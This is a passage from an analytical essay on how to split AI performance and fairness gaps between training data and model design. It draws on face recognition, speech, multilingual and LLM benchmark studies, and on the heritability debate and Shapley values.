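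The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. But compression accounted for 87.5% of the variation in the gender gap and 90.8% in the age gap. Ordinary checks would not have revealed the seed's effect, because error rates on recordings similar to the training data differed by only 0.04 points across six seeds.

Ginjala and colleagues measured the ethnic gap as the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates, divided by the overall error rate. The gap's standard deviation across seeds was 0.108. In a two-by-two grid with one run per cell and the same variation, the interaction would have a standard error of about 0.22 and would have to exceed roughly 0.42 to be significant at the 5% level.

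The seed mattered less with 960 hours of more varied recordings, where its effect exceeded that of compression in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. The amount of chance variation can therefore depend on the data, so an estimate of it from one dataset may not apply to another.

### Face recognition

*Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Deng, 2019) reports results for all four cells of the grid. Its models judge whether two photographs show the same person. One training set, Globalface, has 2 million images in proportions close to the world's population. The other, Balancedface, has 1.3 million images and equal numbers of people in four groups, which the researchers label Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African.

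They trained the same network with a standard loss function, called Softmax, and with an adaptive one. The adaptive version demands a wider separation between different people's faces in groups that the model finds harder to recognise. The accuracy figures, in per cent, were:

| Training data and loss | Caucasian | African | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globalface, standard | 95.62 | 89.98 | 5.64 |
| Balancedface, standard | 94.18 | 91.42 | 2.76 |
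| Globalface, adaptive | 94.53 | 94.05 | 0.48 |
| Balancedface, adaptive | 94.30 | 94.45 | −0.15 |

Changing both the data and the recipe narrows the gap by 5.79 points. If the data change first, they contribute 2.88 points and the recipe 2.91. If the recipe changes first, it contributes 5.16 points and the data only 0.63. The interaction is 2.25 points, because the adaptive loss almost closes the gap on its own, so balancing the data afterwards can narrow it only slightly more.

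Wang and Deng published all four results but did not calculate either split. They repeated the comparison with two other standard losses, CosFace and ArcFace, and adaptive versions of each:

| Standard loss | Reduction in the gap | Data's share if changed first | Data's share if changed second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 5.79 | 50% | 11% |
| CosFace | 4.26 | 53% | 37% |
| ArcFace | 2.23 | 58% | 42% |

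With CosFace and ArcFace, the data account for more than half of the reduction under one baseline and less than half under the other. So even someone who had all four systems could support either side of the dispute by choosing which change to make first.

The test contains 6,000 pairs of photographs per group, which gives each gap a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. If we treat the four systems' errors as independent, the Softmax interaction of 2.25 has a standard error of about 0.9. The ArcFace interaction is only 0.36, so it could easily be zero. Wang and Deng report no repeated training runs, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

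The result also depends on what counts as data and what counts as recipe. Balancedface is a third smaller than Globalface, so its effect reflects both its balance and its smaller size. The adaptive loss needs a racial label for every person in the training set, and an analyst could count those labels as additional data.

Another of their experiments keeps the training set at 12,000 people, of whom either 70% or 40% are Caucasian. With a standard loss, the more even mixture narrows the gap between Caucasian and African faces from 7.70 to 5.50 points. With the adaptive loss, it narrows the gap from 3.10 to 1.22. The data therefore contribute either 2.20 or 1.88 points of the total 6.48-point reduction (34% or 29%). The choice of baseline hardly matters here, and the recipe contributes about twice as much as the data in either order.

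When Wang and Deng switched to balanced data with Softmax, accuracy rose by 1.44 points on African faces and fell by the same amount on Caucasian faces. With ArcFace, the switch narrowed the gap by 1.30 points, but 1.19 points of that came from lower accuracy on Caucasian faces. The adaptive loss did more for the worse-off group. On Globalface, the adaptive version of ArcFace raised accuracy on African faces by 1.00 point and lowered it on Caucasian faces by 0.29.

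*Frequency Matters* (Huber, Boutros and Damer, 2025) compared a model trained on all four groups with four models that were each trained without one group. Measured bias fell only when Caucasian faces were left out, and it fell because accuracy on those faces dropped sharply. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) found that training on African faces gave more equal results than training on a balanced set. Equal numbers of training examples are therefore only one possible baseline, and they do not guarantee equal accuracy.

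These figures may also differ from what users experience. A face recognition system accepts a match when the similarity score passes a threshold. According to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), most studies report accuracy with a separate threshold for each group, but a deployed system may use the same threshold for everyone.

**Changing the architecture.** Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) state the design position most strongly in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, arguing that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". They trained 29 architectures with different settings, 355 runs in all, on gender-balanced parts of two datasets, CelebA and VGGFace2. The gap between men and women varied considerably across architectures. Among the more accurate models, overall error was only weakly correlated with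 the gap (0.11 on one dataset and 0.29 on the other), so choosing the most accurate model doesn't reliably give the fairest one.

This shows that design matters when the data are balanced in this way. It can't show that the data matter less, because the data were the same in every run and so couldn't cause differences between runs. The balanced data could still cause a large gap that all the architectures share. Even with equal numbers of men and women, one group's photographs may be less varied or less clear.

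Dooley and colleagues also cite a finding that untrained face recognition networks have gaps similar to those of trained ones. The gaps in untrained networks cannot come from training data, and could instead come from differences between the test photographs. When Wang and Deng added blur or noise to test images, the gap between Caucasian and African faces widened, which supports the idea that the images themselves contribute.

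One of Dooley and colleagues' comparisons does change the data. An existing technique randomly mislabels some training images from the better-served group, which is a deliberate form of levelling down. They applied it to several architectures, including two that they had found by automated search. For each test photograph, they counted how many images of other people the model placed closer than an image of the right person. The gap is the difference between the average counts for men and women. On CelebA it was:

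| Architecture | Original labels | Some labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC_010 | 2.27 | 5.46 |
| SMAC_000 | 2.18 | 0.03 |

Changing the labels widens the gap by 3.19 with SMAC_010 and narrows it by 2.15 with SMAC_000, so the sign of the data's contribution depends on the recipe. Dooley and colleagues report all four figures but emphasise the figure of 0.03. The table gives no standard errors, and SMAC_010's overall error rate roughly tripled, from 4.14% to 12.27%, so the reversal may be partly due to a bad training run. SMAC_000's error rate rose too, from 3.25% to 5.20%.

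### Languages

The structure of a language is a third possible cause of a performance gap, besides data and model design. Agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, build long words from many separate endings, while in fusional languages, such as Spanish, one ending often carries several meanings. An earlier study of 50 languages found that language models did worse on agglutinative ones. This may be because these languages have many rare word forms, so the training data contains few examples of each.

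Language models perform worse for languages with complex word structure. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, find this surprising because children learn complex but regular word systems early. They tested three possible explanations: tokenizers cut words in the wrong places, tokenizers are generally less efficient for these languages, or the models have less text to learn from. They found no evidence for the first and some for the second. The gap shrank most when the amounts of text were equal, but only after they corrected for how computers store different languages.

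The correction matters because file size is a poor measure of how much content a text contains. The usual encoding stores an English letter in one byte, a Greek or Cyrillic letter in two and a Hindi character in three. Suppose a language needs twice as many bytes as English to express the same content, and two models are trained on a gigabyte of text each, one in English and one in that language. An analyst who measures data in bytes would conclude that the models had equal amounts and attribute any remaining gap to the language or the model. An analyst who measures it by content would see that the second model had half as much to learn from, so the difference in data may explain part of the gap.

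*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) re-examines all three of Arnett and Bergen's explanations and argues that other differences between the languages or experiments could have influenced each conclusion. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider literature and finds that gaps often shrink when researchers equalise how models divide text, how computers encode it and how much of it models see. This makes it less likely that some languages are inherently much harder to model. But these changes involve both data and design, so we can't tell from the overall pattern how much each contributes.

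Nobody can train a model on Turkish text that has Spanish word structure, so no experiment can vary the structure of a natural language while keeping everything else fixed. Researchers can vary the amount of text and the tokenizer. Training a model on each language with every combination of two amounts of text and two tokenizer designs would take eight runs, and would show how the gap between the languages changes with each factor under both baselines. The test should use translations of the same passages and compare the total loss on each passage, because the same content can take more tokens in one language than in the other, which would make an average per token misleading.

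## Attributing gaps from published results when retraining is impossible

Outsiders can't fill in the two-by-two grid for most commercial systems, because the companies keep their training data and code private. But many finished models have published scores. If those models differ in enough ways, an analyst can fit a regression to them and use it to estimate the grid's missing scores, much as an economist estimates what women would earn under the men's pay rule.

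### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and corrected them for random guessing. If yᵢ is the score of model i, their equation is

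ln(yᵢ / (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

The left side is the log-odds of the score. On the right, cᵢ is training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The period effect δₜ is the advantage of models released in period t over those from the earliest of three periods. The developer effect νⱼ is the advantage of developer j over a comparison group of small developers. The remainder εᵢ is what the other terms don't explain for that model.

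The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2. Dividing any other effect by β and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent compute multiplier. Microsoft's effect is 1.407, so a small developer would need about 60 times as much compute to match one of its models. For DeepSeek, whose effect is 0.282, the multiplier is 2.3.

Some of these estimates are very imprecise. OpenAI's effect is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692, so even if we treat β as exactly known, the 95% interval for OpenAI's multiplier runs from about 0.2 to 550.

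Mertens and colleagues call the developer effect "secret sauce". They list high-quality datasets and teacher models among its possible ingredients, as well as fine-tuning methods and good engineering, so the study can't separate data from recipe. Data can affect every term in the equation. The number of training tokens is part of compute, better public datasets raise the period effect, a company's private datasets raise its developer effect, and a dataset used for only one model ends up in the remainder.

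Microsoft's Phi models were trained heavily on synthetic text, and Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites them as an example of what such data can achieve. But the regression would look the same whether Microsoft's multiplier of 60 was due mostly to data or mostly to the training recipe.

The developer labels are also less clear than they seem. The leaderboard that supplied most of the scores includes 770 models built on 211 base models. A small developer's entry may be a fine-tuned version of a model that Meta or another large company trained, in which case most of its training data came from that company.

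### Shares of variance and shares of a gap

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in log-odds. Developer effects explain between 14% and 34%, depending on which models the sample includes. These figures are Shapley values for how much each factor improves the regression's fit, so they attribute variation across many models to those factors, rather than the gap between two models.

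A factor's share of variance depends on how widely each factor varies in the sample. Suppose that ten times as much compute always adds 0.8 to the log-odds, and that everything else contributes a variance of 0.64 and is uncorrelated with compute. If the standard deviation of log10 compute is 1, compute contributes a variance of 0.8² = 0.64, or half the total. If we keep only models of similar size and halve that standard deviation, compute contributes 0.16, or 20% of the new total, even though ten times as much compute still adds 0.8 to the log-odds.

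In the actual study, the coefficients change with the sample too. The table splits the major developers' models at the median compute, and the last three efficiency gains follow from the published coefficients:

| Sample | Models | Effect of ten times the compute on log-odds | Efficiency gain shared by all developers | Variation left to individual models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5-fold | 47% |
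| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2-fold | 36% |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7-fold | 32% |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 51-fold | 39% |

The shared efficiency gain is calculated from the period effect and compares the latest period with the earliest. It ranges from 1.7-fold to 51-fold, partly because of how score improvements are converted into compute. When extra compute raises scores only slowly, as it does for the larger models, even a modest improvement is equivalent to a lot of compute. The 2.2-fold and 1.7-fold gains are not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

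To explain the gap between two particular systems, we subtract one model's terms from the other's. Mertens and colleagues do this for two pairs. Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 were the best-scoring models of the earliest and latest periods, at 30.2% and 84.6%. Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored 16.6% and 18.0%, although Minitron used about a fiftieth of the compute. The contributions in log-odds, which are rounded, were:

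| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Release period | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute accounts for about 115% of the gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, compared with 32% of the variation among all models. For the other pair, percentages are useless because the total gap is close to zero, but the contributions still show that a better developer effect and a later release date together made up for a large reduction in compute.

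The figure for GPT-4.5 depends on an outside estimate of its compute, 10^27.6 operations. If the true number were ten times smaller and the coefficients stayed the same, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the difference would move to the individual model. Errors of that size are possible. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-4.5.

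Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute came from this source. DeepSeek-V3 then became the top model, and compute contributed 1.5. The published breakdown for this comparison must contain an error, because its parts add up to 1.2 while the printed total is 2.5. The two models' scores imply about 1.8.

### What the comparison developer affects

Mertens and colleagues measure the developer effects relative to small developers, but they could have chosen any other comparison group. If they had chosen Microsoft, every developer effect would fall by 1.407 and the constant β₀ would rise by the same amount. The predicted scores, the effect of compute and the shares of variance would stay the same. The split of the gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 would also stay the same, because it uses only the difference between OpenAI's effect and Meta's.

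The individual coefficients change between samples, sometimes in sign. DeepSeek's is +0.28 in the full sample and −1.16 in the sample of major developers, but this difference seems to come almost entirely from a change in the comparison group. The second sample has no small developers, and its missing coefficient for Nvidia indicates that Nvidia is the comparison group there. In the full sample, DeepSeek is 1.13 below Nvidia, which is close to the 1.16 gap among major developers.

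The comparison group also affects one of the study's headline results, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. For a single model, Mertens and colleagues add up the estimated contributions to its score and calculate what fraction comes from compute, so the result is not a share of variance or of a gap. They report 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

Compute's share depends on the baseline we choose for each contribution. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if we count compute from about 10^18 operations. Counting from 10^22 would give 52% for Llama 2 and 81% for GPT-4.5. If we keep 10^18 but use Microsoft as the comparison developer, the shares become 100% and 105%. The same ambiguity arose when we split an unexplained wage gap into intercepts and slopes. Splitting the gap between the two models is more trustworthy because the baselines cancel.

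The choice of baseline mattered more for wages because men and women had different slopes. Every developer has the same slope for compute in this equation, so there is no interaction in log-odds and the order of changes can't affect the result. Oaxaca describes this shortcut, which removes the index number problem by assumption.

There are signs that this assumption is wrong. Microsoft's effect exceeds DeepSeek's by 1.43 among the smaller models, but the difference is only 0.05 among the larger ones. These estimates are noisy because each developer has few models in the samples, but they suggest that a developer's advantage may depend on scale. If so, how we split a gap between two developers would depend on whose slope we used.

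Mertens and colleagues had too few models to estimate a separate slope for each developer. They tested whether the slope changed over time and found no statistically significant change. But the estimated slope rose from 0.64 in the earliest period to 0.80 in the latest, an increase of 0.16 with a standard error of 0.19, so the test can't rule out a large change.

### The residual called algorithmic progress

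Longer-run studies often credit better algorithms with whatever improvement compute does not explain. Ho and colleagues analysed 231 models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). According to Epoch AI's summary, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). The estimate of a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 comes from this work.

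That total is much less certain than it sounds. A steady 22,000-fold gain over 11 years means halving about every 9 months. Over the same period, halving every 14 months would give a gain of about 700-fold, and halving every 5 months nearly 90 million-fold.

Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to more compute and training data, and 5–40% to algorithmic progress. "Training data" here means the amount of data. Better data of the same size counts as algorithmic progress, so what most people would call data is split between the two categories.

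Later estimates of the annual rate vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold annual reduction, counting only how quickly later models match an existing level of performance.

A commenter on the MIRI essay objected that its result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of compute for what they could do. Any efficient successor looks like rapid progress when compared with an inefficient baseline, so here too the choice of baseline can decide the answer.

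The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives its author's personal view that most of the residual may be better data. The author's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would imply a million-fold gain in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain that. The essay credits Millidge with the best argument for data, which is that developers have replaced uncurated web pages with filtered and synthetic text.

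Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, shows how large such gains can be. In the essay's example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original BERT model's performance with 3% of its training compute. But that 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so part of the apparent gain comes from how the compute is counted. The author also notes that some studies found very rapid progress even after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

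Patel and Han's retraining experiment supports the view that data matter a great deal, at least for small models, but it does not show what share of the 22,000-fold gain came from data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a guess of less than tenfold for improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and a better balance of parameters and tokens. Halving every 8 months over the same period would give about 4,000-fold. Its author has no experience training language models, so the guess deserves little weight by itself, but it shows how much of the residual is open to dispute.

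Calling the whole residual "algorithmic progress" is like calling the whole unexplained wage gap "discrimination". In both cases, the analyst subtracts what the recorded variables explain and names the rest after one of its possible causes. Data quality is like the unrecorded night shifts in the wage example. If we could measure it and add it to the regression, the residual would shrink even though no algorithm had changed.

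An unrecorded factor can also hide algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues point out that larger training sets may force developers to use lower-quality text. If data quality had fallen for this reason, algorithms would have improved by more than the residual. Most of the evidence suggests that data quality rose, but the regression alone cannot show whether it rose or fell.

Another problem affecting the size of the residual is that many of these studies assume all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The newsletter essay, whose author made this assumption in an earlier paper, reports a criticism that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Mertens and colleagues avoid the assumption by including developer effects, but their approach requires each company's advantage to stay constant throughout the period.

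### Training on the test task

An analyst can sometimes adjust for one difference in training data without repeating the original training. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines whether newer models do better simply because they have practised the kind of task in the test. A model that has seen thousands of other multiple-choice questions may do better on a multiple-choice test without knowing more about its subjects. Such practice differs from cheating, where the training data contains the test questions themselves.

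Tailoring training data to benchmarks can be hard to detect. Some developers add question-and-answer examples, while others choose the mixture of texts that gives the best benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selects ordinary documents by their similarity to benchmark examples.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models, divided into those trained before and after November 2023. They fitted

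A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

where A is accuracy, C is training compute, r is the accuracy of random guessing and cₑ is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the newer models' average lead at equal compute, which other studies might call algorithmic progress.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same task-related examples and fitted the equation again. For MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. They also rewrote two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, as multiple-choice tests. The newer models' lead in percentage points was:

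| Test | Before fine-tuning | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the leads after fine-tuning was statistically significant. The Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 model families, which had looked very different, also followed nearly the same trend with compute.

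The researchers strengthened their case by creating the gap themselves. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task examples, which gave the copies a lead of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K over the originals. After they fine-tuned both groups further, each lead shrank to 0.6 points. Newer models also had no significant lead on the usual version of ARC and HellaSwag, where the model rates each answer separately instead of picking from a list, or on MMLU when the researchers tested it the same way. The newer models had therefore probably gained skill at the test format more than knowledge.

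The adjustment also works like a change of baseline. Switching from an older to a newer model adds 7.3 points on MMLU without the extra examples, but only 0.5 points with them. The interaction is −6.8 points, because task examples help a model less if it has already seen many. The 7.3-point gain is relevant to someone who will use a model as released, and the 0.5-point gain to someone who will fine-tune it first.

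This shows how a lead that looks like better use of compute can come from a small amount of relevant data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the problem extends to MMLU-Pro, so some of the period and developer effects that Mertens and colleagues estimated may have the same source. Equal fine-tuning does not fully separate data from recipe, though, because all the models' earlier differences in data remain, and some may cancel against differences in recipe.

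Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) later applied the idea more widely in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuning 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings of the models rose from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

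This paper is good evidence that unequal preparation distorts rankings across many tasks. It does not directly retest newer models' lead over older ones, and two of its three authors also worked on the original study.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a weakness in the adjustment. They fine-tuned one mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. The analyst's choice of fine-tuning data can therefore change the comparison.

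Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It starts with one labelled example, then trains on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding the model for matching its own most common answer. Before this training, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning led the original model by 27 points on average. Afterwards, the lead almost disappeared. Accuracy was nearly the same on questions held out of the training, so the models had not just adapted to the questions they were trained on.

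Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. They may be right, but several of the fine-tuned versions led because of reinforcement learning, and the adjustment gives the original model reinforcement learning too. The gap could close because the original model has now received much the same benefit. Similarly, controlling for occupation in a wage study can remove part of the discrimination the study is meant to measure.

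One exception, a model distilled from the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead after the adjustment. Wang and Heckel conclude that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning itself. A teacher's outputs are training data, so an advantage that remains after adjusting for task familiarity can still come from data.

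## Judging an attribution, and the cases where none is valid

In most of the comparisons so far, the two baselines gave different splits, but each split described a change that somebody could make. In the grid with scores of 60, 72, 58 and 80, new data add 12 points to the old recipe and 22 to the new one. If one of the two systems that combine old and new parts cannot exist, only one of the splits is available. If nobody can change the data without also changing the recipe, the gap has no valid split. An older argument from genetics would rule out far more splits, because its conclusion is that interacting causes never have separate shares.

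### Lewontin's argument

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) was responding to claims about how much of a human trait such as IQ is due to genes. If two people lay bricks, we can measure their contributions to the wall by counting each person's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin thought it made equally little sense to say that so many inches of a person's height come from genes and so many from the environment.

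Geneticists try to avoid this problem with the analysis of variance, which divides the variation among individuals instead of one individual's height. They compare the average for each genotype across all environments, and the average for each environment across all genotypes. The variation that these averages don't explain is interaction plus random error. Lewontin objects that the averages depend on which genotypes and environments are common, so the result describes only one population at one time.

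We can see this by imagining 100 AI systems with the four scores above. Half use each recipe, and the new data are equally common under both. The analysis of variance gives these shares:

| Systems with the new data | Data | Recipe | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| 98 of 100 | 27% | 71% | 2% |

In the first row, the new recipe lowers the score by 2 points on the old data and raises it by 8 on the new data, so its average effect is zero when a fifth of systems have the new data. The recipe's share then rises to 71% because more developers adopt the new data, while the recipes and the four scores stay the same.

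A share of variance also doesn't show what would happen if a factor stopped varying. In the first population, the scores have a variance of 50. If every developer switched to the new recipe, the variance would rise to 77, because the choice of data matters more under that recipe.

The interaction looks small in both rows, although the recipe's effect changes sign. Lewontin warns that a small interaction in such an analysis is not evidence that effects add up, and the same caution applies to Patel and Han's additive fit.

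Lewontin makes an exception for cases where the effects add up, because the difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment. Otherwise, Lewontin recommends studying the norm of reaction, which lists the trait for every combination of genotype and environment. With two datasets and two recipes, that is the two-by-two grid. The argument is therefore convincing against shares of variance, but it doesn't rule out either ordinary split, as long as we read each one as the effect of a stated change.

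### Effects at a stated baseline

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause as the outcome with that cause minus the outcome with a stated alternative, under the same background conditions. In Northcott's invented example, plant height depends on fertiliser and breed, and the analysis of variance attributes 97% of the variation to fertiliser. But a farmer who could either use slightly more of the best fertiliser or plant only the best breed would gain 3 units from the fertiliser and 5 from the breed. With other options, improving the fertiliser would add 7.5 units and improving the breed would add 2.5.

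The effects in this example add up perfectly, so it falls under Lewontin's exception, but we still can't say which cause is stronger without naming the alternatives.

Northcott thinks this explains why dividing one individual's height between genes and environment seems absurd. People tend to imagine a plant with no genes or no environment. Such a plant wouldn't grow at all, so by this comparison each factor accounts for the entire height. Similarly, a language model would be useless without training data or without a training method, so comparing it with a model that lacks one of them can't divide its score between the two.

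Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, discusses a similar reply by the philosopher Neven Sesardic, who argued that an effect found only in one set of conditions is still causal. Oftedal accepts this but doubts Sesardic's further claim that the result will carry over to similar environments, because it is hard to know which environments are similar enough. An AI experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this doubt, since a slightly higher learning rate reversed the ranking of two datasets.

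The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* describes a consensus among philosophers of biology that heritability analyses are misleading about the genetic causes of human traits, though several disagree. AI developers are in a better position than researchers who study human traits, because they can often train the missing systems, while nobody can raise the same person in two environments.

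The Shapley value instead divides credit for a gain among the factors behind it. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists the rules that define it. The shares must add up to the total gain, a factor that never changes anything gets zero, and factors with identical contributions get identical shares. If we break the gain into pieces, dividing each piece separately and adding the results must give the same shares.

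The 20-point gain in the grid has three pieces: 12 points that the new data add alone, −2 that the new recipe adds alone, and 10 that appear only when both are present (the interaction). The rules assign the first piece to the data and the second to the recipe, then divide the interaction equally, so the data get 17 points and the recipe gets 3. The equal division is a rule of fairness, and the four scores don't show that the data caused exactly half of the interaction.

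*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) describes the method as a way of "distributing credit", which it can do here. A company could use it to divide a bonus between a data team and a model team. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that mathematical problems arise when researchers use Shapley values to measure the importance of a model's inputs, and that the remedies add further complexity, such as a need for causal reasoning.

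### Systems that nobody can train

Many AI systems that answer questions about images contain a vision encoder, which converts the image into a form a language model can use. One encoder, CLIP, learns by matching images with captions, while another, DINO, learns from images alone. CLIP usually works better in these systems, but its developers also trained it on far more data.

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained some DINO models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and others on 2 billion web images. They also trained CLIP on the same web images with their captions. DINO consistently did better when trained on the web images than on ImageNet, so we can measure the data's contribution under DINO's recipe.

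Measuring the effect of the data under CLIP's recipe would require training CLIP on ImageNet, which has category labels instead of captions. Adding captions would make it a different dataset. The gap between DINO on ImageNet and CLIP on web data can therefore be split only by changing the data first.

Even that split loses its meaning in another experiment. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO encoders with the same architecture on the same 10 million captioned images. On tests that involve reading text in images, the system with CLIP scored 47.5% and the one with DINO scored 40.0%. The researchers attribute this 7.5-point gap to language supervision, meaning that CLIP learned from the captions.

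This is a sound comparison of the two methods, but it can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the method. DINO ignores captions, so adding them to its data changes nothing, while CLIP cannot train without them. The 7.5-point gap therefore comes from the captions and the method together.

The size of that joint effect also depends on scale. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, CLIP's results mostly stopped improving beyond 3 billion parameters while DINO's kept rising. A DINO model with 7 billion parameters caught up with CLIP on text and charts after training on 8 billion images.

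**Recipes that break down.** An old recipe may work at a small scale and fail at a large one. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han suggest that newer recipes may be valuable mainly because they make large training runs possible. Without them, training can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long. Their version of the GPT-3 recipe showed some instability on one text collection, even in a small experiment.

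If the old recipe fails at a large budget, the grid has no score for it there. Entering zero would credit the new recipe with almost the entire gap, and using the score from a small run would ignore the main reason for adopting the new recipe. It is better to report that the old recipe failed and give no percentages for that budget.

### Data that a model made or selected

When one model learns from another's outputs, the training data reflect the design of the model that wrote them. In Wang and Heckel's tests, the one fine-tuned model that kept its lead had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, whose quality depended partly on how DeepSeek had trained DeepSeek-R1.

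Suppose a small model scores 50 after training on human-written solutions and 62 after training on a larger model's solutions. The new data contribute 12 points. Suppose also that if the larger model's developers had used an older recipe, its solutions would have been worse and the small model would have scored only 53. Then 9 of the 12 points depend on the larger model's recipe. The small model's developer can correctly attribute all 12 points to data, but someone writing about progress in the whole field can't use the same figure to show that data matter more than recipes.

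Reinforcement learning creates a harder problem, because the model trains on its own attempts. Wang and Heckel's method, for example, rewards a model for matching its own most common answer. The model's answers do not exist until training begins, and another recipe would produce different ones. A developer could record one model's answers and train a second model on them, but learning from another model's attempts is a different method.

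If "data" means only the list of problems, a developer can still keep it fixed and fill in the grid. If it means everything the model learns from, changing the recipe also changes the data, so no valid split exists. Patel and Han say that much of AI's progress over the last two years has come from reinforcement learning. Their experiment covers neither reinforcement learning nor synthetic text, so we cannot use it to estimate how much of that progress came from data.

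**Data selected for a recipe.** Developers often choose data by training trial models and keeping what works. The newest collection in Patel and Han's experiment was filtered with a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model. Such a filter may favour text that suits the trial models' recipe. If two teams each select data this way, swapping datasets could lower both teams' scores, even if neither dataset is worse in general.

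In Luo and colleagues' experiments on document order, random order with a decaying learning rate and sorted order with a constant one both scored higher than either of the other two combinations.

All four scores exist, so both splits correctly describe the effect of changing only the data or only the model. But they can't show which order is better in general, because that depends on the schedule. A developer who always chooses the data and model together would never build the mismatched systems, and only needs to know which complete package scores higher. The additive pattern in Patel and Han's grid suggests that the newer collections help many recipes, so this problem is probably milder there.

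### What an attribution can support in a dispute

Suppose a company builds a hiring tool with training data from a supplier. The data include too few older applicants, and the company's design also has a fault. The gap in error rates between older and younger applicants, in percentage points, would be:

| | Faulty design | Sound design |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | 10 | 2 |
| Good data | 2 | 0 |

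The company can say that good data would have removed 8 of the 10 points. The supplier can reply that its data would have caused only 2 points with a sound design. Both statements are true, and both would still be true if data and design were swapped. The Shapley value assigns 5 points to each. A court might consider that a fair way to divide compensation, but it would have to defend the split as fair rather than as a measurement.

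These numbers can show whether a particular repair would have prevented most of the harm, but who was responsible for making it depends on the contract and the law.

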